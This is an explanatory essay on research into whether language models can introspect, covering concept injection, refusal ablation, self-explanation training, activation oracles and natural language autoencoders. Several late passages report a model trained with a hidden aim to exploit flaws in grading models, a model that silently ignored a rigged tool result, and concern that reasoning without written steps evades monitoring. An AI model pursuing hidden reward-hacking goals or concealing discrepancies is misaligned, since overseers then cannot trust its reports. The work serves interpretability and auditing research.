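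The gap between what models choose and what they report may be less general than it appears in the table. In Gemma 4, a family of models from Google, reports either improved along with choices or stayed poor, though a version with faithful reports again stored the tastes early. When the researchers let the Qwen model write out its reasoning before answering, its reports were fairly faithful throughout training. They checked this in only one training run, but it suggests that a model may sometimes need more steps, rather than different weights, to access what it knows.

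The tastes were also unusually easy to put into words, unlike the reasons for a move in Go, because five numbers described each taste completely.

A more basic doubt is whether the reports are about the model at all. The question is how heavily *the model* weighted room size, but it was choosing on behalf of Prometheus. It may have learned only that Prometheus likes small, noisy hotels, and used this both to choose for him and to describe him. Similarly, a novelist might decide what a character orders for dinner and later tell an interviewer what he likes to eat. Her answer has the same source as her decision, but it doesn't tell the interviewer how she writes.

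## Can networks detect their own internal states?

A model that correctly reports a taste for small, noisy hotels may only be describing Prometheus rather than itself. Researchers can avoid this doubt by altering the model's activations while it runs and asking whether it detects the change. They can check the answer because they know exactly what they altered, and nothing in the text reveals the change to the model.

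### Injecting a thought

Lindsey used this method, called concept injection, on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for bread, he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied. He did the same with many other words and subtracted the average of their activations from those for bread. Whatever the prompts have in common cancels out, so the remaining vector, *v*, mostly represents bread.

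He then started a new conversation and told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half the trials. From just before the words "Trial 1" until the end of the model's reply, he replaced the activations *h* at the same layer with

*h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt ended by asking whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

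Another model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model could have inferred the concept from what it had already written, such as a sentence about bread. The false alarm rate came from trials without an injection.

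Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials. It usually missed weak injections, and very strong ones made it write nonsense. In one of the stranger failures, it replied to an injection of "ocean" with, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

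To check whether injections just make the model say "yes", Lindsey asked it unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The injections did not make "yes" more common. The model might also claim to detect a thought as an excuse to talk about bread, so he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

The experiment directly tests three of Lindsey's criteria for introspection: a report must be accurate, depend on the state it describes, and not rely on the model reading its own output. His evidence for the fourth, second-order representation, is indirect. It relies on the model saying that it has noticed something, which a push towards saying "bread" wouldn't obviously cause.

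He also found a sign that models use their earlier states even when they aren't asked about injected thoughts. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But if he also added the bread vector to the activations from before the word, the model tended to say it had meant the word and explain why. Its judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on whether the word fit the conversation.

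### Where the ability comes from

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the experiment with 500 concepts on models whose weights are public, mainly Google's Gemma3-27B. The chat version never reported an injected thought when there was none. The base version, which had only been through pretraining, reported detecting a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one, so its reports did not indicate whether a thought had been injected.

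To find out which stage of training made the difference, Macar and colleagues tested another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published a version from each stage. The ability first appeared after preference training, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. When they repeated this training, the model's detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, but when they trained it on the preferred answers alone, it was 13.5 points below. Preference pairs from any one domain helped at least a little.

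This training included no injections, so it never rewarded the model for detecting them. The ability to detect them seems to be a by-product. On theories that base a state's content on its function, this makes it harder to argue that any state of the detector means "someone has altered my activations".

The ability also depended on the role Gemma was given. Gemma did best as the assistant in the usual chat format. It did worse when the researchers swapped or removed the roles, though it still raised no false alarms. It did raise false alarms when they asked it to write a story about an AI that reports its internal state, or to continue a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob.

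### A default "no"

Macar and colleagues then traced how Gemma detects an injection, using interpretable features much like those that had revealed how Claude adds 36 and 59. They found two stages:

1. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of "evidence" features respond. Each is sensitive to certain directions in the activations, and a stronger injection activates it more. Some relate to the concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others normally respond to interjections in casual writing.
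2. In later layers, "gate" features push the model towards answering "no". They are most active when nothing unusual has happened. The evidence features suppress them, and if they suppress them enough, the model says "yes".

To test this account, the researchers injected concepts but reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the suppressed gate values into runs without an injected concept, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

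A much simpler mechanism would be a single direction in the activations that makes the model say "yes", which some concept vectors happen to point along. Macar and colleagues tested this by injecting the difference between two concept vectors, and then its exact opposite. If the simpler mechanism were responsible, at most one of the two injections could trigger detection. But both did in 23.3% of pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily.

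The default "no" may hide much of what the model can detect. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this training also teaches them to deny having thoughts. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations. Removing that direction from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The model detected and correctly named 24.1% of the concepts, up from 4.6%. Adding a single trained vector to the network raised detection on new concepts by about 75 percentage points, without any false alarms.

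How much a false-alarm rate of 7.3% matters depends on how common injections are. When the model's refusal direction is removed, its "yes" answers are correct about 90% of the time if half of all conversations contain an injection, but less than 1% of the time if one in 1,000 does.

### Why so many apples?

Noticing an injected concept and naming it seem to be separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies, but it named the right concept no more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. Llama's best figures were 31.7% and 12.9%.

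Qwen answered "apple" in 3,542 of the 4,733 cases where it named the wrong concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. The models guessed common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If they had some grasp of the concept, we would expect near misses instead, such as "cake" for "bread".

When Qwen named the right concept, it was probably because the injection pushed it towards the word. Its wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its reply, while its correct ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen still detected it about as often, but with injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that something in us registers a disturbance to our thinking, and we then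 make up a plausible explanation for it.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that models have access to the content of injected concepts. They injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only during an earlier part of the conversation, so the injection was no longer active when the model answered. The model detected just 0.3% of the injections, but 39.9% after it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. After reading the document, its choices among nine concepts carried 1.05 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection's effects can persist in the network, and make a word more likely, without the model recognising them.

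They also found that models under injection sometimes agree with odd claims. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself, so Lederman and Mahowald relied on the layers where it distinguished the two. Even at those layers, at one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often when asked whether it had received a thought itself than to any of these other questions, so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect. It may do so in a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made that model favour "yes" just as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater.

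### An oddity without an injection

A model that says "yes" may have detected only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's trials "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are always true together. They separated the two by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and made the prompt strange instead. The prompt might tell the model, at length, that it is obsessed with sushi and can't stop thinking about it.

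When Gemma-3-27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it reported an injection in 10.9% of trials that had one, 48.5% of trials that had an obsessive prompt instead, and none of the ordinary trials. The errors on obsessive prompts are partly excusable because the model had no option for "you told me to think about it". Given the same two options, a person who had just read a page about sushi might reasonably say that the researcher put the thought there.

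Singh and colleagues therefore also offered "prompt manipulation" as an answer. Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows with one wording of the question:

| What the researchers did | Model says "nothing" | Model says "injection" | Model says "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

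The model answered "injection" more often after an injection than after the prompt, so its answers carried some information. But once it had detected an injection, it was almost as likely to give the prompt as the cause. With another wording, it performed close to chance.

This result is weaker evidence against Lindsey because, in the main version of the experiment, Llama detected injections best at layer 2 of 80, where the activations still mostly encode the words of the text. An injection there may resemble a change to the prompt more than Lindsey's injections did. Singh and colleagues also accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, much as a person can notice an intrusive thought without knowing its cause. A model's failure on their test therefore shows that Lindsey's result has a simpler explanation, but not that the model can't introspect.

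*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) makes the model's task harder in a different way. The researchers keep the visible text the same but vary the position at which they alter the model's internal state, and the model has to report that position. A general sense that something is odd would not be enough. The study concludes that models process information about the altered state and regulate whether that information reaches their answer. Still, a separate oddity detector at each position could also identify the altered one, without representing anything as the model's own state.

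### Reading one's own activations

Injected thoughts are artificial, so asking models about activations that occur without injection might be a better test. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it.

The researchers first chose a direction in the model's activation space. They then ran sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" through the model and scored each one by how far its activations pointed in that direction. They labeled sentences with high scores 1 and the others 0. Next, they gave the model many labeled sentences, followed by a new sentence whose label it had to predict. They didn't explain what the labels meant, so it seemed that the model would have to use its own activations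 to predict them.

Llama-3.1-8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best with a direction in its activations that separates moral from immoral behaviour, and worse with directions that account for little of the variation in those activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their own activity.

But the model may have predicted the labels from the sentences alone. If a label depends on how strongly the activations represent immorality, anyone who can recognise immoral behaviour can predict it from the text. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the representations of the separate words, before any layer had processed them. These classifiers matched or beat the model for directions chosen by how much of the activations' variation they capture. The researchers also computed an arbitrary direction from shuffled moral labels. The activations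 still determined the labels based on this direction, but those labels no longer corresponded to anything obvious in the text, and the model did barely better than if it had always given the more common answer.

So this task doesn't require privileged access. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. In this study, models were given false claims that conflicted with what they had learned, for instance that a man who worked in Paris had worked in London. The models then had to predict how strongly their activations favoured each answer. Llama 3 70B correctly predicted which of three levels applied to the correct answer 46% of the time. A classifier that saw only two names from each example, and not the false claim, was right 50% of the time.

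Ji-An and colleagues had also asked models to *control* their activations by making them resemble those for one of the labels. Aoki and colleagues object that an outsider could work out from the examples what the model was supposed to do. A model that writes an immoral sentence when the examples call for one has changed its activations, but any change in what a model writes involves a change in its activations.

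### The part a model can put into words

Neither result explains why a model can report some of its states and not others. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the states that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is able to talk about, whether or not it is about to. For each layer ℓ they computed

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*final ÷ ∂*h*ℓ

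Here *h*ℓ stands for the activations at that layer and *h*final for the activations at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how a small change in *h*ℓ affects *h*final. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 texts to capture what a state makes the model likely to say generally, rather than in one context. Multiplying a state by *J*ℓ and applying the network's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. The J-space is their name for the states that can be built from a few of these word directions.

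The words in the list make sense mainly in the middle layers. In the first third of the network they are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they are the next word of the output. In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. The list showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven", although neither appeared in the output. In another test, the model picked a sport without naming it, and the list showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, the model named rugby as its pick.

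They then split each concept's vector into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the part inside put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the part outside did so in 5%. When they also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, that 5% fell to zero. Most of what the network represents about a concept therefore seems unavailable for report.

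Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the injected-thought experiment, but they started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected something, so their version tests only whether the model can name the injected concept. When nothing was injected, the model's top answer was "elephant", which was already among the J-space words while the model was reading the question. The answer looks like a random guess, but it may have been an accurate report of something the model was representing. This explanation may not apply to the "apple" answers, because Lederman and Mahowald looked for "apple" inside Qwen with a cruder tool and found hardly any trace of it.

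The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired this research. It holds that we are conscious of information when it enters a "global workspace" that many parts of the brain can use. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary that Anthropic invited, they distinguish two properties such a system needs: making information available throughout the system, and monitoring itself. They think the J-space has the first. For example, if researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model reads a Spanish passage, it identifies the passage as French and gives "Bonjour" as the word for hello. It still continues the passage in Spanish, so its ability to write Spanish doesn't depend on the part it can report.

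Dehaene and Naccache find only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. While the model was concentrating on citrus fruits, the J-space contained "thinking" and "imagery" as well as "orange". The first two words may represent the model's own thinking, or they may come from the instruction to concentrate. A better example is "damn", which appeared when the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. Base models also have a J-space but seem to lack this kind of reaction, which fits Macar and colleagues' finding that base models can't detect injected thoughts.

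They also list differences between the model and the brain. Information in a forward pass never loops back to earlier layers, and the model can hold about six separate ideas at once, while people can hold three or four. They suspect the J-space contains little about how the model does automatic tasks, which would explain why Claude could not say how it had added 36 and 59.

### Models that don't report what they contain

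A model can also contain information that doesn't reach its answers. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. He altered their activations in several ways while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether their computation had changed. For comparison, he included runs with no changes, runs with random changes, and an outside copy of the model that saw only the text.

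He scored the answers by how often a model gave an altered run a higher detection score than an unaltered one, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007. In the two models he studied most closely, a simple classifier could tell from the activations whether he had altered them, with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. By the last layer before the answer, it made no errors. A version of one model that he had trained to report such changes also got every test case right.

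One model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but it was less confident in that answer when something had. Its confidence scored 0.647. We might expect this if a default answer were blocking a weak signal, as the gates do in Gemma.

Ferrara's result seems to conflict with the others, but his models were smaller, and most of his changes weren't meaningful concepts. Lindsey found that Claude detects random vectors much less often than concepts. Removing the refusal direction also improved detection in other models with 8 to 32 billion weights, so some models of this size may detect changes but need help reporting them.

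Meaningful states can go unreported too. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a state associated with pain into models. The state changed their behaviour, and a classifier could still detect it where the answer was forming. But the models almost never reported it more often than in matched controls, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points. After training, a model could name the state without error.

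### Which requirements the reports meet

The experiments meet the requirements for self-understanding to different degrees:

| Experiment | Accurate | Caused by the state | Advantage over a reader of the text | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude or Gemma notices an injection | Sometimes, with few or no false alarms | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since an oddity detector would be enough |
| A model names the injected concept | Less often | Yes | Yes | Not needed, since the injection favours the word |
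| Llama predicts labels from its activations | Often | Unclear | No | No evidence |
| Claude reports a concept swapped into the J-space | Usually | Yes | Yes | Only hints |
| Ferrara's untrained models report a change | No | No sign of it in their answers | No | No evidence |

The advantage in the fourth column is only over someone who can't see the activations. A classifier that reads them needs far less computation than a language model and was far more accurate in Ferrara's tests. A model that notices an injection might not be introspecting by Song and colleagues' definition, because an outsider could do better with less computation. But their definition excludes outsiders with special knowledge, and it is hard to say whether that covers what Ferrara's classifier learned from examples of altered and unaltered runs.

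None of these experiments tests whether a model understands how its states lead to its answers. A model that correctly reports an injection of "bread" has detected something unusual, but it may not be able to predict how the injection will affect what it writes next. Researchers could test this by asking the model, once it has noticed an injection, which of several later answers would have been different without it. They could then rerun the conversation without the injection to check its claim.

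## Training networks to describe their own internals

Ferrara trained a model to report whether he had altered its activations, and it got every test case right. His models without this training could not do so. Ordinary training does not compare a model's account of its workings with the workings themselves. Researchers can add that comparison by running an experiment on a network, recording the result and training a model to predict it.

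### Questions that an experiment can answer

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained one model, the explainer, to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

1. What does this feature respond to? A feature here is a direction in the target's activations. If "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" activate it strongly, a good answer is "city names". Automated methods supply the answers by summarising the text that activates each feature. A description is good if another model can use it to predict where the feature will be active.
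2. What happens if someone swaps an activation? The target reads "Paris is the capital of" and would continue with "France". The researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", then record whether the answer changes, and to what.
3. Which words in the input mattered? The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B". The researchers delete the hint and record the new answer.

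For questions about features and swaps, the explainer also receives the activation. Li and colleagues insert the vector where the network would normally have the numbers for a word, so the explainer processes it as part of the question. Training then minimises

*L* = −average of log *p*(correct answer | question)

where *p* is the probability the explainer gives to the correct answer. If this is 1 in 100, the loss is about 4.6, and if it is 1 in 2, the loss is about 0.7.

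When a model explains "itself" in these experiments, the researchers train a copy of it to describe the original, whose weights stay fixed. Li and colleagues accept that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense.

### Self against other

They compared models that had learned to explain themselves with models that had learned to explain each other. The scores for whole activations are correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are percentages of answers that were exactly right:

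| Question | Target | Target explains itself | Other model explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a whole activation responds to | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 21.1 |
| What a swap would do | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| What a swap would do | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| What removing the hint would do | Qwen3-8B | 62.7 | 14.6 |
| What removing the hint would do | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2 | 33.1 |

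The explainers in the top row were trained only on single features, so whole activations were a new kind of input. Qwen's score of 21.1 is worse than the score of about 39 that Li and colleagues got by copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data.

In the bottom row, Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself. The two were about equally good at predicting whether Llama's answer would change without the hint, but Llama named the resulting answer correctly only 24.9% of the time, about chance for four options. Li and colleagues still see a kind of privileged access here, because each model explained itself better than it explained the other. If Qwen were just easier to explain, Llama should have explained Qwen better than itself, and it didn't. Even so, Llama had no advantage over outsiders in explaining how a hint had affected it, since Qwen did this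 better.

### A shared format

Each network represents information as numbers in its own format, so a direction that stands for cities in Llama may stand for nothing in particular in Qwen. A copy of Llama can use a vector from Llama as it is, while Qwen first has to learn to translate it. A sceptic can therefore object that Llama's advantage comes from sharing a format with the target and involves no self-monitoring. A woman may read her own shorthand more easily than her colleagues can, even in a note from twenty years ago, but she can do so without noticing what she is thinking now. Similarly, the researchers give the explainer a vector from a different run.

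Li and colleagues' results largely support this objection. They also used Llama-3.1-70B, which has about nine times as many weights, to explain Llama-3.1-8B. When the large model had to learn the translation from scratch, it scored only 12.6 on whole activations, compared with the small model's 49.7. They then fitted a translation beforehand by training a linear map from the small model's activations on a text to the large model's activations on the same text. This raised the large model's score to 33.8, closing 57% of the gap. On single features, it closed the gap completely.

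The remaining gap might reflect something that only the model itself has, or a linear map might be an imperfect translation. The second explanation seems more likely, because Llama-3-8B, a separate model with the same design and similar training, did as well as the model itself, scoring 49.3 without any translation.

Li argues that shared representations make self-explanation efficient, because a different model has to learn to translate the representations as well as learn the task. With 1,024 training examples per layer, Llama had reached 71% of its final score on features, while Qwen had reached 35%. This advantage could count as privileged access if that only requires doing better than another model with the same resources. But it gives us no reason to think that the explainer represents the vector as a state of its own.

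The objection about shared format is weaker for swapped activations. When Li and colleagues withheld the activation from the explainer, Qwen still predicted 59.9% of its own outcomes correctly, more than Llama did with the activation. A shared format can't explain that result, because Qwen had no activation to read. Its advantage probably came partly from predicting how it would complete the sentence, as in the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues suspected. The task tests whether a network can predict the effects of changing its internal states, which a system that understood its own computation should be able to do. But the activation added only about four percentage points, so most of Qwen's success did not depend on reading the state in question.

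### Explanations that go out of date

Training a model to explain its behaviour may also change that behaviour, so the explanations it learned are no longer true. Li listed this as an open problem because researchers might have to keep running new experiments to correct the explanations.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that they often don't have to. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered exam questions with and without a hint, then trained it to say how removing the hint would change its answer. To discourage changes in the answers themselves, they minimised

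explanation error + λ × drift

where drift measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones, and λ sets how much the drift counts.

Some answers changed during training despite the drift penalty. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, and the trained model answers B both times. The explanation that matches the training data is "my answer would change", but the correct one is now "my answer would stay the same". On new questions where the two explanations differed, the model gave the one that was true of its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for judgements about who was at fault in a personal dispute, and 63% for whether the model would refuse a request from a user with a particular job or role. Without the drift penalty, the answers changed much more, and the explanations fitted the original model better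 than the current one.

Guo and colleagues then trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, while keeping its answers close to those of the original Qwen. The correct explanations for the two models agreed on only 53% of examples. Qwen still described itself correctly 69% of the time, compared with 88% after training on explanations of its own behaviour. Its descriptions also fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's.

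It's not clear how wrong the training explanations can be before this stops working. In another experiment, the researchers kept updating the explanations to match the model's current behaviour, but made some of them wrong at random. The model learned to describe itself when at least 70% were right, but not when 60% or fewer were. By this standard, Llama's explanations should have failed, but they didn't. Perhaps systematic disagreements do less damage than random ones, because another model's mistakes about Qwen are still sensible answers to the question.

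A plausible explanation of the whole effect is that a model can most easily learn what a similar model would do by reporting what it would do itself. If so, the same computation should produce both the answer and the explanation. Guo and colleagues tested this by copying activations between pairs of questions and measuring the effect on the answer and the explanation. Changes that affected the answer tended to affect the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the drift penalty. Like Atkinson and colleagues' comparison of choices and reports, this is evidence of a common cause.

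The model could also describe behaviour it had learned separately. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions without training it to explain them, and it explained 90.5% of the answers correctly. A model trained to explain exam questions but not taught the nonsense answers predicted these explanations no better than chance.

This result is about which behaviour a model describes, and doesn't show that the model has an advantage over an outsider. Each model also learned to answer only one kind of question, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that the models have "metacognitive awareness". A model could explain the effect of a hint by working out what it would answer without one. It would then be right about how its answer depends on the hint, even if it represented nothing about how it gets from the question to the answer.

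### Asking questions about activations

Explainers like these can answer only the kinds of questions they trained on. An activation oracle is a model that takes as input a target model's activations and any question in plain language. Anthropic trained oracles on activations from ordinary text and conversations. The oracles had to answer questions about the instructions a model was following, classify the text, and predict the words before or after the point where an activation came from.

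One test used a target that had learned to give clues to a secret word without saying it. The researchers gave an oracle some of the target's activations and asked, "What is the secret word?" On this test and two of three others, oracles matched or beat the best earlier method, even though they had trained only on activations from before the target learned its secret.

An oracle may also infer things that its target has not. In Anthropic's example, a model represents several facts about a user but has not inferred from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess people's nationality could draw this conclusion from the same activations, and we would wrongly attribute it to the target. Hewitt and Liang's largest probe had the same fault, but an oracle is a whole language model, so it can add far more than any probe.

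### From an activation to text and back

The question can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question changed their trained oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. Their own method involves no questions. It uses two models that start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from this text alone.

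Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so training rewards accurate reconstruction instead. The score is

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average of all the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), is a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), each is off by only 0.08, and the score is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.5 = 0.84.

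Before this training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each of many texts, and showed both models the summaries it wrote. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. The summaries taught the verbaliser to write readable English, but they also taught it Claude's guesses about what goes on inside a model.

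The two models could have scored well by developing a private code, in which the text doesn't mean what it appears to mean. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the text carries most of the information.

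In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 before it used the tool, and had relied on that answer. The researchers then traced the computation, with a method like the one they had used for 36 + 59, and found that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 in advance.

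The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture states that affect behaviour. They asked Claude for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The verbaliser's description of one activation mentioned this reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to Claude's own activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it did more than push the model towards a word. However, the effect was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

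### How the descriptions fail

The verbaliser's descriptions often contain fabricated details. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the description of a rhyme about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Claims about the general subject are more reliable than names and quotations, and so are claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Readers can check these claims against the text, but not claims about what the model was planning or suspected.

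The verbaliser may make false claims partly because of how it is scored. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt it most, but deleting false claims on the right subject hurt it more than deleting irrelevant ones. If a text is about Korean royal records, a description that names a source the text never mentions may still help the reconstructor. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Training rewarded the verbaliser for helping the reconstructor, not for telling the truth, so on theories that base content on function, it's unclear whether it has failed at anything.

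Even an accurate description of an activation covers only what that activation contains. It doesn't show how the network combines its states or which algorithm it uses. For example, when Claude adds 36 and 59, a verbaliser might describe an activation as representing "near 92" without describing how Claude gets from there to 95.

Anthropic tries to use independent methods to confirm what the descriptions suggest before fully trusting it. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He worried that people would catch fewer problems by reading what models write, and concluded that it was becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly.

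### Whose understanding is it?

Verbalisers and many oracles start as copies of their targets, but this doesn't mean that the target is describing itself. Training changes the copy's weights, the copy runs separately, and the target never receives the description. Similarly, a neurologist who learned to tell what you were thinking from a brain scan would understand something about you, but this wouldn't be self-understanding, even if she were your identical twin. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see an advantage in this separation, because a verbaliser might describe a state honestly even if the target would lie about it.

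Because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model, it is harder to tell where its descriptions come from. In one test, the target had learned from invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of flaws in the models that grade chatbots, and its hidden aim was to exploit those flaws. An AI investigator discovered this aim in 12% to 15% of attempts with the verbaliser and in less than 3% without it. The descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, but the verbaliser's own weights also stored information about it. The verbaliser might have found the study in the target's activations, or it might have recognised the behaviour and supplied the name from its own weights.

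The case for crediting the target is stronger when training adds almost nothing to it. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* describes an adapter with only a few thousand parameters that feeds a model's activations back into the same model in place of a word. The model can then describe them, sometimes more accurately than the descriptions used to train the adapter. When a model answers a multi-step question without writing out its reasoning, the method can often recover an intermediate fact that the model worked out. A few thousand parameters can't store the meanings of all these activations, so most of the ability to interpret them must already be in the model. Llama-3.1-8B also scored 43.3 on whole activations before Li and colleagues trained it, not far below the 49.7 it scored afterward.

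So a model may be able to interpret its own states when given them as input, but this is different from understanding them as they occur. A woman who talks in her sleep may understand a recording of it the next morning, but that doesn't mean she understood what she was saying at the time.

The models in Guo and colleagues' experiments come closer to describing themselves, because the same weights produce the behaviour and the explanation, and the explanation changes when the behaviour does. But the models learned to describe how their answers depend on a hint, which is much easier than describing the steps that lead to an answer.

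Suppose researchers trained a copy of Claude on the results of tracing many computations, and the copy correctly described how Claude adds 36 and 59. The description would be useful, but if the original Claude still told people that it carries the 1, it would be odd to say that Claude now understood how it adds.
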